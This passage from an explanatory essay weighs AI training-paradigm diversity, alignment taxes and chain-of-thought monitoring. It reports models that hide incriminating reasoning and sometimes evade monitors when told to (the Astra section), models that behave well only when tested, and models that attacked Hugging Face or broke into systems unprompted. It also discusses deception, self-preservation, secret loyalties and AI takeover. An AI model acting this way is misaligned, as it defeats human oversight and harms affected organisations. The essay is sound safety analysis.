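The calculations so far assume that every method is equally risky and that nobody learns anything before choosing. Suppose instead that there are two paradigms, and each is equally likely to carry a 2% risk or an 18% risk, independently of the other. A developer who picks one blindly faces an average risk of 10%. A developer who can identify the safer one before relying on it does better:

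| The two paradigms | How often | Risk of the safer one |
|---|---|---|
| Both low-risk | 25% | 2% |
| One of each | 50% | 2% |
| Both high-risk | 25% | 18% |

The average is now 6%. The improvement comes entirely from the middle row, where there is a difference to discover.

The tests have to detect that difference reliably. If they identify the safer method 75% of the time when the two differ, the risk is 8%, and if they do no better than a coin toss, it returns to 10%. Bad tests could be worse than choosing at random if a dangerous model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, while a safer but less capable model makes visible mistakes. If the tests favoured the dangerous method 60% of the time, the risk would be 10.8%.

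Testing must also be much safer than full use. If testing the rejected method carries a tenth of the risk of relying on it, the total risk is 7.3%, still lower than with a blind choice. If testing carries half the risk, the total is 12.5%, and the developer would have been safer leaving the second method alone. Small experiments are safer, but they may not reveal a danger that appears only in a very capable model.

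Finally, developers have to act on the results. If each method has a company behind it and both companies deploy regardless, the risk is 19% when one failure is enough to cause harm, almost double the risk of choosing one method blindly. This example therefore supports researching several methods but deploying only the safest. Reasoning models spread from one lab to the rest in a similar way, but mainly because of their test scores, so competition can make labs converge quickly on a method that may not be the safest.

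The example also assumes that the two risks are independent. If models trained by both methods learn the same dangerous behaviour from the same web text, they will be safe or unsafe together, and comparing them won't help. A better comparison would be with a method whose designers started from a safety problem, as LawZero did with its proposed Scientist AI.

### Insurance against a shared flaw

An alternative may be worth keeping even after developers have settled on one method. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on transformers, and someone discovers a type of request that bypasses any transformer's safeguards. If engineers can't fix the flaw quickly, these organisations must either keep using unsafe systems or switch them off. If another kind of model were ready, they could move their most important work to it.

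The value of such a backup depends on how likely the flaw is and how much damage the backup would prevent. With invented figures:

```
chance of a flaw that forces transformers out of use:    5%
loss without a backup:                                   100
loss with a backup:                                       20

value of the backup = 0.05 × (100 − 20) = 4
```

Society should therefore be willing to spend up to 4 on the backup. If there is an even chance that the backup has the same flaw, it is worth only 2. A text diffusion model converted from a transformer, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, may be a poor choice because it could share the transformer's flaw.

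A method that has worked only at small scale, like text diffusion, isn't much of a backup. An organisation that had to replace its AI within weeks would need a trained model of useful size, working software and people who understood both. No company has much reason to pay for this, since its competitors would benefit from the backup too.

A training method kept as a backup adds less danger than a second method in everyday use, because it can stay in a controlled setting until people need it. But once someone has shown that it works, rivals may copy and release it, so the developer can't guarantee that it will remain only a backup.

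### One Western project or several

A government could reduce the number of separate attempts at artificial general intelligence (AGI) by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether this would be wise. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the work as a rough research note. It finds the answer very unclear, but guesses that having only one project would probably be worse. Its main considerations are:

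| Issue | Why one project might be better | Why it might be no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western labs | No rival to beat by cutting corners | Regulation could slow a race, and labs may also compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could create a lead large enough to allow a pause | China might pool its own resources and speed up |
| Theft of models | Fewer security systems to defend, and more money for each | A more valuable target would attract more serious attacks |
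| Concentration of power | None | No Western competitor to expose abuses or offer the public an alternative |

Forethought favours competing projects over a single one mainly because a single project would concentrate power. A small group in charge of the only advanced project could build AI with "secret loyalties", meaning hidden biases towards that group's interests, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. The group might then use the AI to seize permanent control of the country. Formal checks could reduce this danger, but a powerful project could abandon them more easily than it could escape competitors.

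The most direct argument for a single project appears in a reader's comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned AIs, which act as people intend, and misaligned ones. More projects mean more draws, even if none of them is racing. If each draw carries a 5% risk of misalignment and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of five projects produces a misaligned AI is almost 23%.

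The commenter's case also depends on attack being easier than defence, so that a bad AI does more harm than a good one can prevent. People die easily and can't come back, and an AI might gain control by threatening a small number of them. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore offer little protection. The commenter would prefer one tightly controlled project that inspects each new AI, uses the aligned ones for safety research, and builds another only when it is confident of the result.

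A co-author of the note replied that a single responsible lab could improve the odds for everyone. It might find and share a way to align very capable AI, produce convincing evidence that standard training makes AI seek power, or show that safe development can be profitable. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He thinks the benefits of one good lab clearly outweigh the harm from one bad lab at current levels of capability, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world.

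The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable discoveries to their competitors. If they did, the commenter estimated a 75% chance that sharing an alignment solution would meaningfully change catastrophic risk, compared with 30% for evidence of power-seeking and 20% for better safety practices. The commenter and the defender of multiple projects both became more pessimistic after companies released models that lied blatantly and customers kept using them. The defender still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

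Both sides argue from the number of projects, but the strength of their arguments depends on how different those projects are. If five labs use the same method and would fail together, closing four of them would barely reduce the risk of misalignment, which weakens the case for merging the labs. Their similarity also weakens part of the case for keeping them separate, because there is less hope that some will succeed where others fail. However, if any of them did find a solution, the rest could easily adopt it.

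Merging the labs wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of training paradigms. One well-funded project could investigate several, and the exploration model in section 2 suggests that it would have more reason to do so than competing labs that copy each other's discoveries. Diversity could also fall while companies continue to compete. Forethought suggests limiting a central project's power by allowing it only to pretrain and safety-test models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. Their products would still compete, but all would share the same pretrained base and any flaw in it.

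The same trade-off would apply to a project run by several countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for such a project. Shared control might reduce the danger of a national coup, but a sole international project would still be a single attempt to develop AGI.

### AI systems with different goals

A stronger proposal than keeping several labs open is to have many different AI systems limit each other's power. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS Nexus*, calls this "agentic neurodivergence". It proposes deliberately giving AI systems different objectives, such as maximising welfare, following moral rules, seeking truth or exploring new ideas, with no system in overall charge. If one became harmful, others closer to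 human interests would cooperate against it.

Some proponents of diversity as a safeguard argue that it is necessary because perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They conclude that nobody can fully predict or control a sufficiently general AI. But Turing's result only rules out a procedure that works for every program, so engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs. A system could also be safe enough to use without a proof that it will never fail.

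An earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2025), includes a probability argument for diversity. If agents are independent and have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. For ten agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. This calculation extends the bottom row of the table for four labs. However, the chance that at least one becomes harmful rises to 65%, so the argument is reassuring only if the other agents can contain it.

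To test the proposal, the researchers ran ten ethical debates among commercial models and ten among open ones, and analysed 1,029 comments in total. They used prompts to give the models different priorities, including some unrelated to human values. In the commercial group, which included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Grok, a human expert tried to provoke the models. In the open group, the researchers gave this role to two models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama.

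The commercial models rarely changed their positions, and their comments covered a narrow range of ideas. The open models changed position far more often, and their comments formed more than 12 clusters of meaning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the open models' variety as a sign of resilience, because a group with varied opinions is less likely to agree on a harmful one. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) adds that the commercial models' rigidity made them hard to push towards harmful positions, but would also make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong.

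The results are weak evidence that diversity makes AI safer. The two groups had different provocateurs as well as different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness or diversity. The provocateurs in the open group also persuaded other models to accept or tolerate extreme arguments. A model that is easy to influence can become worse as easily as better. The researchers measured shifts in meaning, tone and complexity during debates, which don't show whether one AI could stop another from attacking a power grid. They acknowledge that open models need more governance to keep their variability from causing harm.

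The experiment also varied the models' goals more than their training. The models came from different developers, but all were language models, and the researchers assigned their roles through prompts. The definition of neurodivergence allows for differences in architecture, but doesn't require them. Diversity of goals and diversity of training can occur separately:

| | Same training paradigm | Different training paradigms |
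|---|---|---|
| **Same goal** | Four copies of one chatbot, all advising patients | A transformer and a diffusion model, both advising patients |
| **Different goals** | One chatbot with separate prompts to protect patients, cut costs and find fraud | A cost-cutting transformer and a patient-protecting diffusion model |

Giving AI systems different goals can help when the danger is that they will all pursue one objective too far. It offers little protection against a shared technical flaw, since an attack that works on a transformer may succeed whatever goals its prompt sets. Training the systems differently might protect against such a flaw, but they could still all serve the same harmful purpose. Systems with different goals may also reach a compromise that leaves people worse off.

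### How suddenly a new paradigm might arrive

Testing several paradigms before choosing one takes time, and Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, thinks there may be very little. He doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost all intellectual work. He expects superintelligence to arrive abruptly, from a different learning algorithm that is closer to the brain's.

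His main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning system whose design fits into a small genome, yet people with essentially that one design invented farming, science and rockets. He thinks this shows that a relatively simple and powerful learning algorithm exists and that researchers haven't found it. He also thinks it would need little computing power, and guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train such a system to human level with about a thousandth of the computing power that labs were using for language models in 2022.

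Byrnes expects a sudden advance because he thinks a brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, much as AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself. Language models, by contrast, acquire useful abilities early by imitating what people have written. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would look unimpressive until its developers had solved nearly all the hard problems. He estimates that they would then need at most about 30 person-years of more research to reach superintelligence, which could take two years or almost no time.

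If Byrnes is right, the tests in the 6% example would come too late. Researchers would have little reason to test the new method while it could solve only toy problems, and soon after it became interesting, it might be too dangerous to test. Uniformity among the frontier labs wouldn't help much either, because tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford to train the new system. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out alignment methods and secure testing procedures before the new paradigm seems relevant.

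Byrnes also thinks public campaigns against language models could backfire. Researchers developing alternatives often describe their approaches as more controllable, more robust or easier to interpret, and can present themselves as allies of the campaigners. Byrnes considers most of these researchers sincere but mistaken. By his reasoning, a neolab that found a far more efficient learning method could be dangerous even if it had chosen that method because it seemed safer.

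Critics accept that a new paradigm may appear but expect it to develop more gradually. Developers will probably build weaker versions first and combine them with language models, which would connect the new method to existing progress. Early versions should also be inefficient, so a large computing cluster could produce a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

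Critics also dispute the comparison with board games. One estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players. A company with idle chips might make that increase quickly, but it might be slow for one that already uses all the chips it can buy. Another critic points out that evolution works in small steps, so the brain must consist of many parts that were useful on their own. A possible reply is that engineers copying a finished steam engine might have nothing that works until they add the last part.

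The gradual progress of linear attention and text diffusion, described in section 4, partly supports the critics. But both methods stayed close to the dominant paradigm, and Byrnes is worried about a much larger change. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise huge profits. His figures are guesses about an algorithm nobody has found, so they are a reason to prepare for a sudden change but can't show how likely one is.

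### How much safety research would carry over

A new paradigm would be less dangerous if researchers could study it with the tools they already have. This bears on Nardo's second argument, because a varied field would need less extra safety research if most findings applied to several kinds of system. Suppose safety research on one paradigm takes 100 units of work, and 60 of those produce results that carry over to the others. Studying four paradigms would then take 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 units instead of 400.

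How well research carries over depends on what it requires of the system:

| Research on language models | What a new system would need | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous skills or deceptive behaviour | The ability to take the test | Yes, though a given score may predict something different |
| Training a model to have a hidden goal, then checking whether auditors can find it | Some way to train specific behaviour | Mostly |
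| Breaking internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret | Only a few parts active at any time | Quite possibly |
| Reading the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions | Reasoning in words | No, if it reasons only in internal numbers |

There is a general reason to expect the third kind of research to work. A system that knows many subjects needs only a small part of its knowledge for any one task, so researchers can concentrate on the active parts. Different systems that learn about the same world may also represent it in similar ways. If so, researchers could translate the internal activity of an unfamiliar system into concepts they have already identified in language models, or even into English.

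Developers could use a language model they trust to monitor a new kind of system, search its training data for problems or repeat old safety experiments on it. Language models will probably also help design their successors. An untrustworthy model could sabotage that work or pass its own goals on to the new system, so making today's models safe would still matter if something else replaced them. But better-behaved language models might also speed up the development of a dangerous successor, because they would be more useful to its developers.

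The main difficulty is that researchers may be able to repeat an experiment on a new kind of system and still find that the original conclusion doesn't hold. A personality test that reliably identifies flattery in language models might not predict how a different system will behave. A new system might also be better at recognising tests. Researchers would have to check each test against the system's later behaviour, which takes time and is possible only if the system is safe enough to observe. The case for reusing existing research assumes that systems are at least as powerful as current language models but not vastly superhuman, and according to Byrnes that stage might be very short.

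If systems from different paradigms represent the world in similar ways, safety tools developed for one should work on the others, but the systems may also share blind spots, which would make diversity less protective. If their representations differ greatly, their failures should be more independent, but researchers will have to develop more of their tools from scratch. Researchers could start measuring this trade-off now by running the same safety experiments on transformers, state-space models and text diffusion models, and recording how well each tool works and how often the models fail in the same way.

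## Developers who choose a method for safety reasons

An alternative training method can protect people only if somebody keeps working on it. A company that chooses a safer but less competitive method may lose customers and staff to rivals and then have to give the method up. Whether developers can avoid this depends partly on how much control people have over which technologies succeed.

### Whether competition leaves developers a choice

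Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, believes people have very little control over the course of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical limits and economic incentives have largely fixed it in advance. This is a strong form of the technological determinism mentioned in section 2. Their evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Civilisations without contact also converged. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies.

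Barnett and colleagues explain apparent exceptions by whether a good substitute exists. The United States could almost give up on nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce energy. Nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues expect AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, to win because they also lack a good substitute. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

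According to a more cautious theory, military–economic adaptationism, people can refuse a useful technology, but countries that do so risk losing wars and companies risk losing customers, so adopters have more influence in the long run. This is more convincing for whole civilisations over centuries than for one industry over a few years. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when resources and power were less concentrated in a few states. That is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but it doesn't show that competition also determines which of several rival designs of the same technology is adopted.

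Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can at least influence the order in which technologies arrive. Deliberately speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technology development. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels on price. He also points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts, so a useful technology doesn't always spread as soon as it becomes possible. He objects that technological determinists can't be proved wrong, because they can say that any neglected technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The AI researcher Kulveit adds, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, that determinists ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

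OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company could make its models better at mathematics but has prioritized automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, takes this as evidence that labs can choose which kinds of progress to pursue, though he thinks competition pushes them towards automating their own research.

The disagreement over training methods is narrower than it first appears. By Mechanize's own test, a society can do without a technology that has a good substitute, so developers could stay with a safer method if it worked almost as well as the most competitive one.

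### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, time or money that a developer gives up by choosing a safer method over the most competitive one. Suppose a lab would earn 100 a year with the most competitive method and 80 with a safer one:

```
alignment tax                                    100 − 80 = 20
extra revenue from customers who value safety                8
savings on fines and lawsuits                                5

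cost that somebody still has to bear         20 − 8 − 5 =    7
```

Because the last figure is above zero, the lab's owners must accept lower profits, or donors or a government must make up the difference. If it were below zero, competition would favour the safer method.

A safer method does more damage to a lab's competitive position if it slows the lab's growth than if it sets the lab back once. Suppose two labs start with equal computing power, and one doubles it every year while the other, which uses the safer method, increases it by 80% a year. After five years, the slower lab has only 59% as much computing power as its rival. It may also have lost researchers who want to work with the largest machines.

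The tax can also fall. If a safer method costs 150 for a result that a rival method gives for 100, and becomes 20% cheaper each time its total use doubles, it will cost 96 after two doublings. Renewable energy followed roughly this path, and in such a case a temporary subsidy can be enough. But if the rival method gets cheaper just as fast, the safer one will always cost 50% more and will always need a subsidy. Determinists and supporters of differential technology development disagree mostly about which of these cases is typical.

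### Why readable reasoning helps oversight

Written reasoning is the best current test of whether labs will accept an alignment tax. A person or another program can search a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons this can work. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and hard enough tasks require it.

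The necessity comes from the transformer's design. Information moves up through the layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Suppose a task takes 1,000 successive steps and each layer performs one:

| Layers of processing per token | Times the model must write something before it finishes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 200 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

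The more processing a model can do between tokens, the less it has to write. Its writing is usually readable because it learned language from human text. But this habit is less dependable than need, since a model can leave out anything it doesn't have to write down.

Rewarding reasoning models only for results also helps, because a model then gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look innocent. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to keep to a rule of basing rewards on what the model achieves and not on its reasoning. He says OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to break that rule. Korbak and colleagues explain that if users saw the reasoning, embarrassing passages could create pressure to train it to look safe, and the developer would then be less able to tell what the model was really doing.

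Pachocki acknowledges that hiding the reasoning had a second purpose, which was to prevent distillation, where rivals train their own models on another model's output. OpenAI says safety mattered more, but hiding the reasoning served both purposes, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

Readable reasoning has already proved useful. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). Korbak and colleagues, however, treat readable reasoning as one of several layers of protection. The written reasoning can be incomplete, and some harmful actions may take too little thought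 to show up in it.

Labs adopted readable reasoning because it raised scores, as section 4 described. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls the safety benefit a coincidence. Readable reasoning therefore had no alignment tax for its first two years, and its popularity isn't evidence that labs will make sacrifices for safety.

### Why hidden reasoning may be cheaper

A model that reasons in words must reduce thousands of internal numbers to a single token, then convert that token back into numbers before it can continue. Latent reasoning avoids this by feeding the original numbers directly back into the model. Critics call these numbers "neuralese" because people can't read them.

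One way to build such a model is the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth. The data pass through some of the layers more than once before the model writes a token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and sends the data through 40 of them three times:

```
60 layers used once          60
40 layers used three times  120

depth per token             180
```

The model stores only 100 layers but does 180 layers' worth of processing. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. A lab that refused to use loops would then pay two to ten times as much for the same performance, which few companies could afford for long. Hidden reasoning also makes distillation harder, which gives the developer a second commercial advantage.

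The saving may be far smaller in a frontier model. Repeating a layer lets a model apply the same knowledge again, whereas a new layer also gives it room for more knowledge. Astral Codex Ten asked a language model to estimate the benefit of each, measured in generations, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimates were 0.03 of a generation for doubling the depth with loops and 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, and the answers varied widely with the task, but they illustrate the uncertainty about whether keeping reasoning readable would take up almost none of a lab's computing budget or most of it.

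Labs have two reasons not to loop indefinitely and drop written reasoning altogether. Each pass uses computing power that could be used to write more tokens, so beyond some point extra loops are wasteful. Training is the larger obstacle. Astral Codex Ten points out that models learn to reason in words partly from the many people who have written out their own thinking. There is no similar collection of examples of reasoning in internal numbers, and nobody has yet found a way to train a model to rely completely on such reasoning. Readable reasoning therefore still has an advantage, though a better training method could remove it.

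### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

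Pachocki added that the depth of OpenAI's present models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means the number of layers that information passes through before the model writes a token. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for example, Astra's depth would be at most 240. As Astral Codex Ten explains this defence, a model that reaches a depth of 180 with loops can hide no more steps between tokens than one with 180 real layers, and nobody objected when labs added real layers. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether looping has much to do with hiding the chain of thought, and treats the details of Astra's architecture as rumour.

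OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless reports that Astra was less monitorable in the company's own tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it found that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. However, its confidence in Astra's better behaviour rests partly on the kind of monitoring that has become less reliable.

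Looping may not be the main cause. Pachocki blames three other changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them more capable even without written reasoning. According to the Understanding AI newsletter article *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, more capable models may naturally write less, but looping probably contributes as well.

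It cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the other model succeeded on 20% of tasks, Astra would succeed on about 68%. The cause of this large improvement is unclear because Astra differed from earlier models in both training and architecture. To isolate the effect of the architecture, OpenAI would have to train looped and unlooped versions on the same data and compare them.

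As of late 2026, at least one leading model does part of its reasoning in loops and still writes out the rest. Several critics told Kahn that rivals would copy the technique and take it further, which worried them more than Astra's own reasoning. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report based on TechCrunch, repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

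### A shared norm without a threshold

Many people on both sides of this dispute had agreed on what developers should do. Korbak and colleagues' paper had 41 authors, including Pachocki, Greenblatt and researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They asked developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

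*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of monitorability, legibility and coverage. A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. An ordinary language model can score both, so even a small lab could afford to track them.

When The Information's report appeared, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The 2025 paper drew no such line and allowed a developer to adopt an architecture without readable reasoning if the developer weighed the risks and recorded the decision. It also accepted that losing a little monitorability might be worthwhile if the same change made a model much better aligned. OpenAI did much of what the paper recommended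 by publishing Astra's decline, and then released the model. The norm led to disclosure, but it couldn't settle whether the release was acceptable because nobody had agreed on a minimum score.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote the paper, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical requirements. Without one, each lab faces the same incentives as in the exploration dilemma. A lab that gives up hidden reasoning bears the whole disadvantage itself, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry.

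Employees can also press a lab to keep a practice that puts it at a disadvantage, but they may take a personal risk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who co-wrote the 2025 paper. Understanding AI reports that the three had been pushing inside the company for industry-wide commitments on monitorability, and Korbak believes he was dismissed for this. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who are unsure what is allowed may be slower to object next time.

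Readable reasoning is part of the dominant paradigm, and latent reasoning is an alternative to it. A lab that rejects latent reasoning for safety reasons narrows the range of methods, so someone who wants more diversity and someone who wants better oversight could disagree about the decision.

### AI that answers questions but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. They propose instead a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but pursue no goals in the world.

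A Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Today's chatbots are trained to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people rate highly. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would assess separately whether the sentence was true. It would also keep several theories when the data fit more than one. If a theory with a 70% chance of being right implies that a drug is safe, and another with a 30% chance implies that it is dangerous, the system should report a 30% chance of danger, whereas a chatbot might confidently say that the drug is safe.

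But customers may prefer agents. The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this argument in 2016, and it has two parts. The economic part resembles Mechanize's example of the thousand robots. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets the AI act directly will be faster and cheaper.

The other part is about intelligence. An agent may learn much faster because it can choose which data to collect. Suppose the aim is to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a chemical reaction starts. A system that repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range needs at most ten tests. One that has to learn from measurements other people happened to make could need hundreds. If that advantage is general, agents will be better than tools even at answering questions.

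Bengio and his colleagues don't assume that everyone will stop building agents. They suggest that a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, which checks what an agent is about to do and blocks actions that seem too dangerous. This would greatly reduce the alignment tax. Take an agent that needs 50 steps of one minute each to finish a job:

| Who approves each step | Time per check | Total time |
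|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 50 minutes |
| A person | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| A guardrail | 6 seconds | 55 minutes |

Human approval makes the job take six times as long, while the guardrail makes it take 10% longer. A company might well accept the smaller delay, especially if its insurer or a regulator demanded a check. As a guardrail, the unusual method also doesn't have to beat agents. It can be used alongside them, much as AlphaFold is still used alongside chatbots that can use it as a tool.

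This is a good answer to Gwern's economic point, provided the guardrail is accurate, but a weaker one to the point about intelligence. If agents learn faster, the guardrail may eventually have to evaluate plans too complex for it to assess reliably. A Scientist AI could in principle rank experiments by how much each would reveal and leave people to run them, but that would bring back some of the delay. A guardrail trained on the same web text as the agent might also miss the same problems, as section 6 described for models that evaluate each other.

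Another risk is that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. A short program could do the same without a user. Keeping the system non-agentic therefore depends on who has access to it as well as how it was trained.

Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. As a nonprofit, it can keep operating without winning customers away from AI agents. It launched with about $30 million in donations, roughly half a percent of what OpenAI was then thought to spend on experiments in a year. That is enough to test a guardrail on small models, but not to train a rival to the leading ones. The 2025 paper is a proposal, so it can't show how capable a Scientist AI would be or how large its alignment tax would be.

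Governments can pay for such work directly. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose original plan also involved checking an AI system's actions before they take effect. The check would use a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a precise definition of safety, and would allow an action only with a proof that the risk stayed below an agreed limit. Engineers might be able to write such a model for a power grid, but nobody knows how to write one for a whole society. The programme can support diversity by funding slow, specialised work that a commercial lab would have little reason to fund. The privately funded alternatives in section 5 depend more on investors' hopes of a large return.

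### How long commitments last

A developer can promise to put safety first, but competitors may make the promise hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its pledge to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which Anthropic will delay work as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

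The new condition is reasonable because, if Anthropic stopped while equally advanced rivals carried on, the dangerous models would arrive at about the same time, and a company that cares about safety would have less influence over them. But the condition also limits the promise to periods when Anthropic would give up little by keeping it. A lab with a three-month lead can pause for up to three months and still be first. When Korinek and Vipra studied the market in late 2024, the leading models were nearly interchangeable, and in a market like that hardly any lab has enough of a lead to pause and stay first.

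Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was only the most striking example. Another decision Anthropic made at about the same time fits his view less well. It refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic lost a customer, but the department still had a supplier. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so new users may have made up some of the lost revenue, though many people who install a free app never pay for it.

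OpenAI and Anthropic each say they voluntarily paused part of their training for a few weeks that summer, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic paused within months of weakening its promise to do so, which suggests that a recent and embarrassing incident can influence a lab more than the wording of its policy. A pause lasting months, made before anything went wrong and while a rival was catching up, would be better evidence of commitment.

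Even a long pause in training wouldn't sustain an alternative method, because the lab would resume with the same architecture, objective and data as before. If a safer method is two years behind and the leading labs stop for a month, the gap shrinks to 23 months, and only if somebody works on the safer method during that month. A promise to devote 5% of a lab's computing power to the safer method every year would do more for diversity than an occasional pause, and outsiders could check it more easily if the lab published its accounts.

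### What could keep alternatives going

Public funding has the best record, though mostly in other industries. Drago's example of renewable energy shows that governments can support a technology through years of losses until it becomes competitive. But solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, so buyers had little reason to refuse solar power once it was cheaper. A non-agentic AI would be a different product from an agent, and falling costs might not persuade customers who want the work done for them. Governments also had decades to make renewable energy cheaper. Drago thinks there is much less time for AI, because people who lose their jobs to automation will have less money to spend on alternatives.

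Public funding works faster when the government is also a customer. Drago mentions that the Apollo programme gave manufacturers of integrated circuits a stable early market. A health service could similarly agree to buy a diagnostic system that shows how it reached each conclusion, even if an opaque one scored slightly higher. The developer would have revenue as well as a grant, and other hospitals could see whether the system worked.

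Shared norms are easier to adopt and have had mixed results. The 2025 paper on monitorability probably made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent about Astra, since its chief scientist, Pachocki, had asked developers to report such results, but it didn't prevent the decline. Pachocki doubts that voluntary action is enough. He wants the labs' safety policies to become mandatory standards for further development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

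A mandatory standard imposes the alignment tax on every competitor. In the earlier example, a lab that chose the safer method alone would earn 20 less than its rivals. If the law required every lab to use it, each might earn less, but none would lose customers to a less careful competitor. This benefit disappears if labs in another country can ignore the rule and sell to the same customers, so several governments would probably have to adopt the same standard. Pachocki also wants governments to make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

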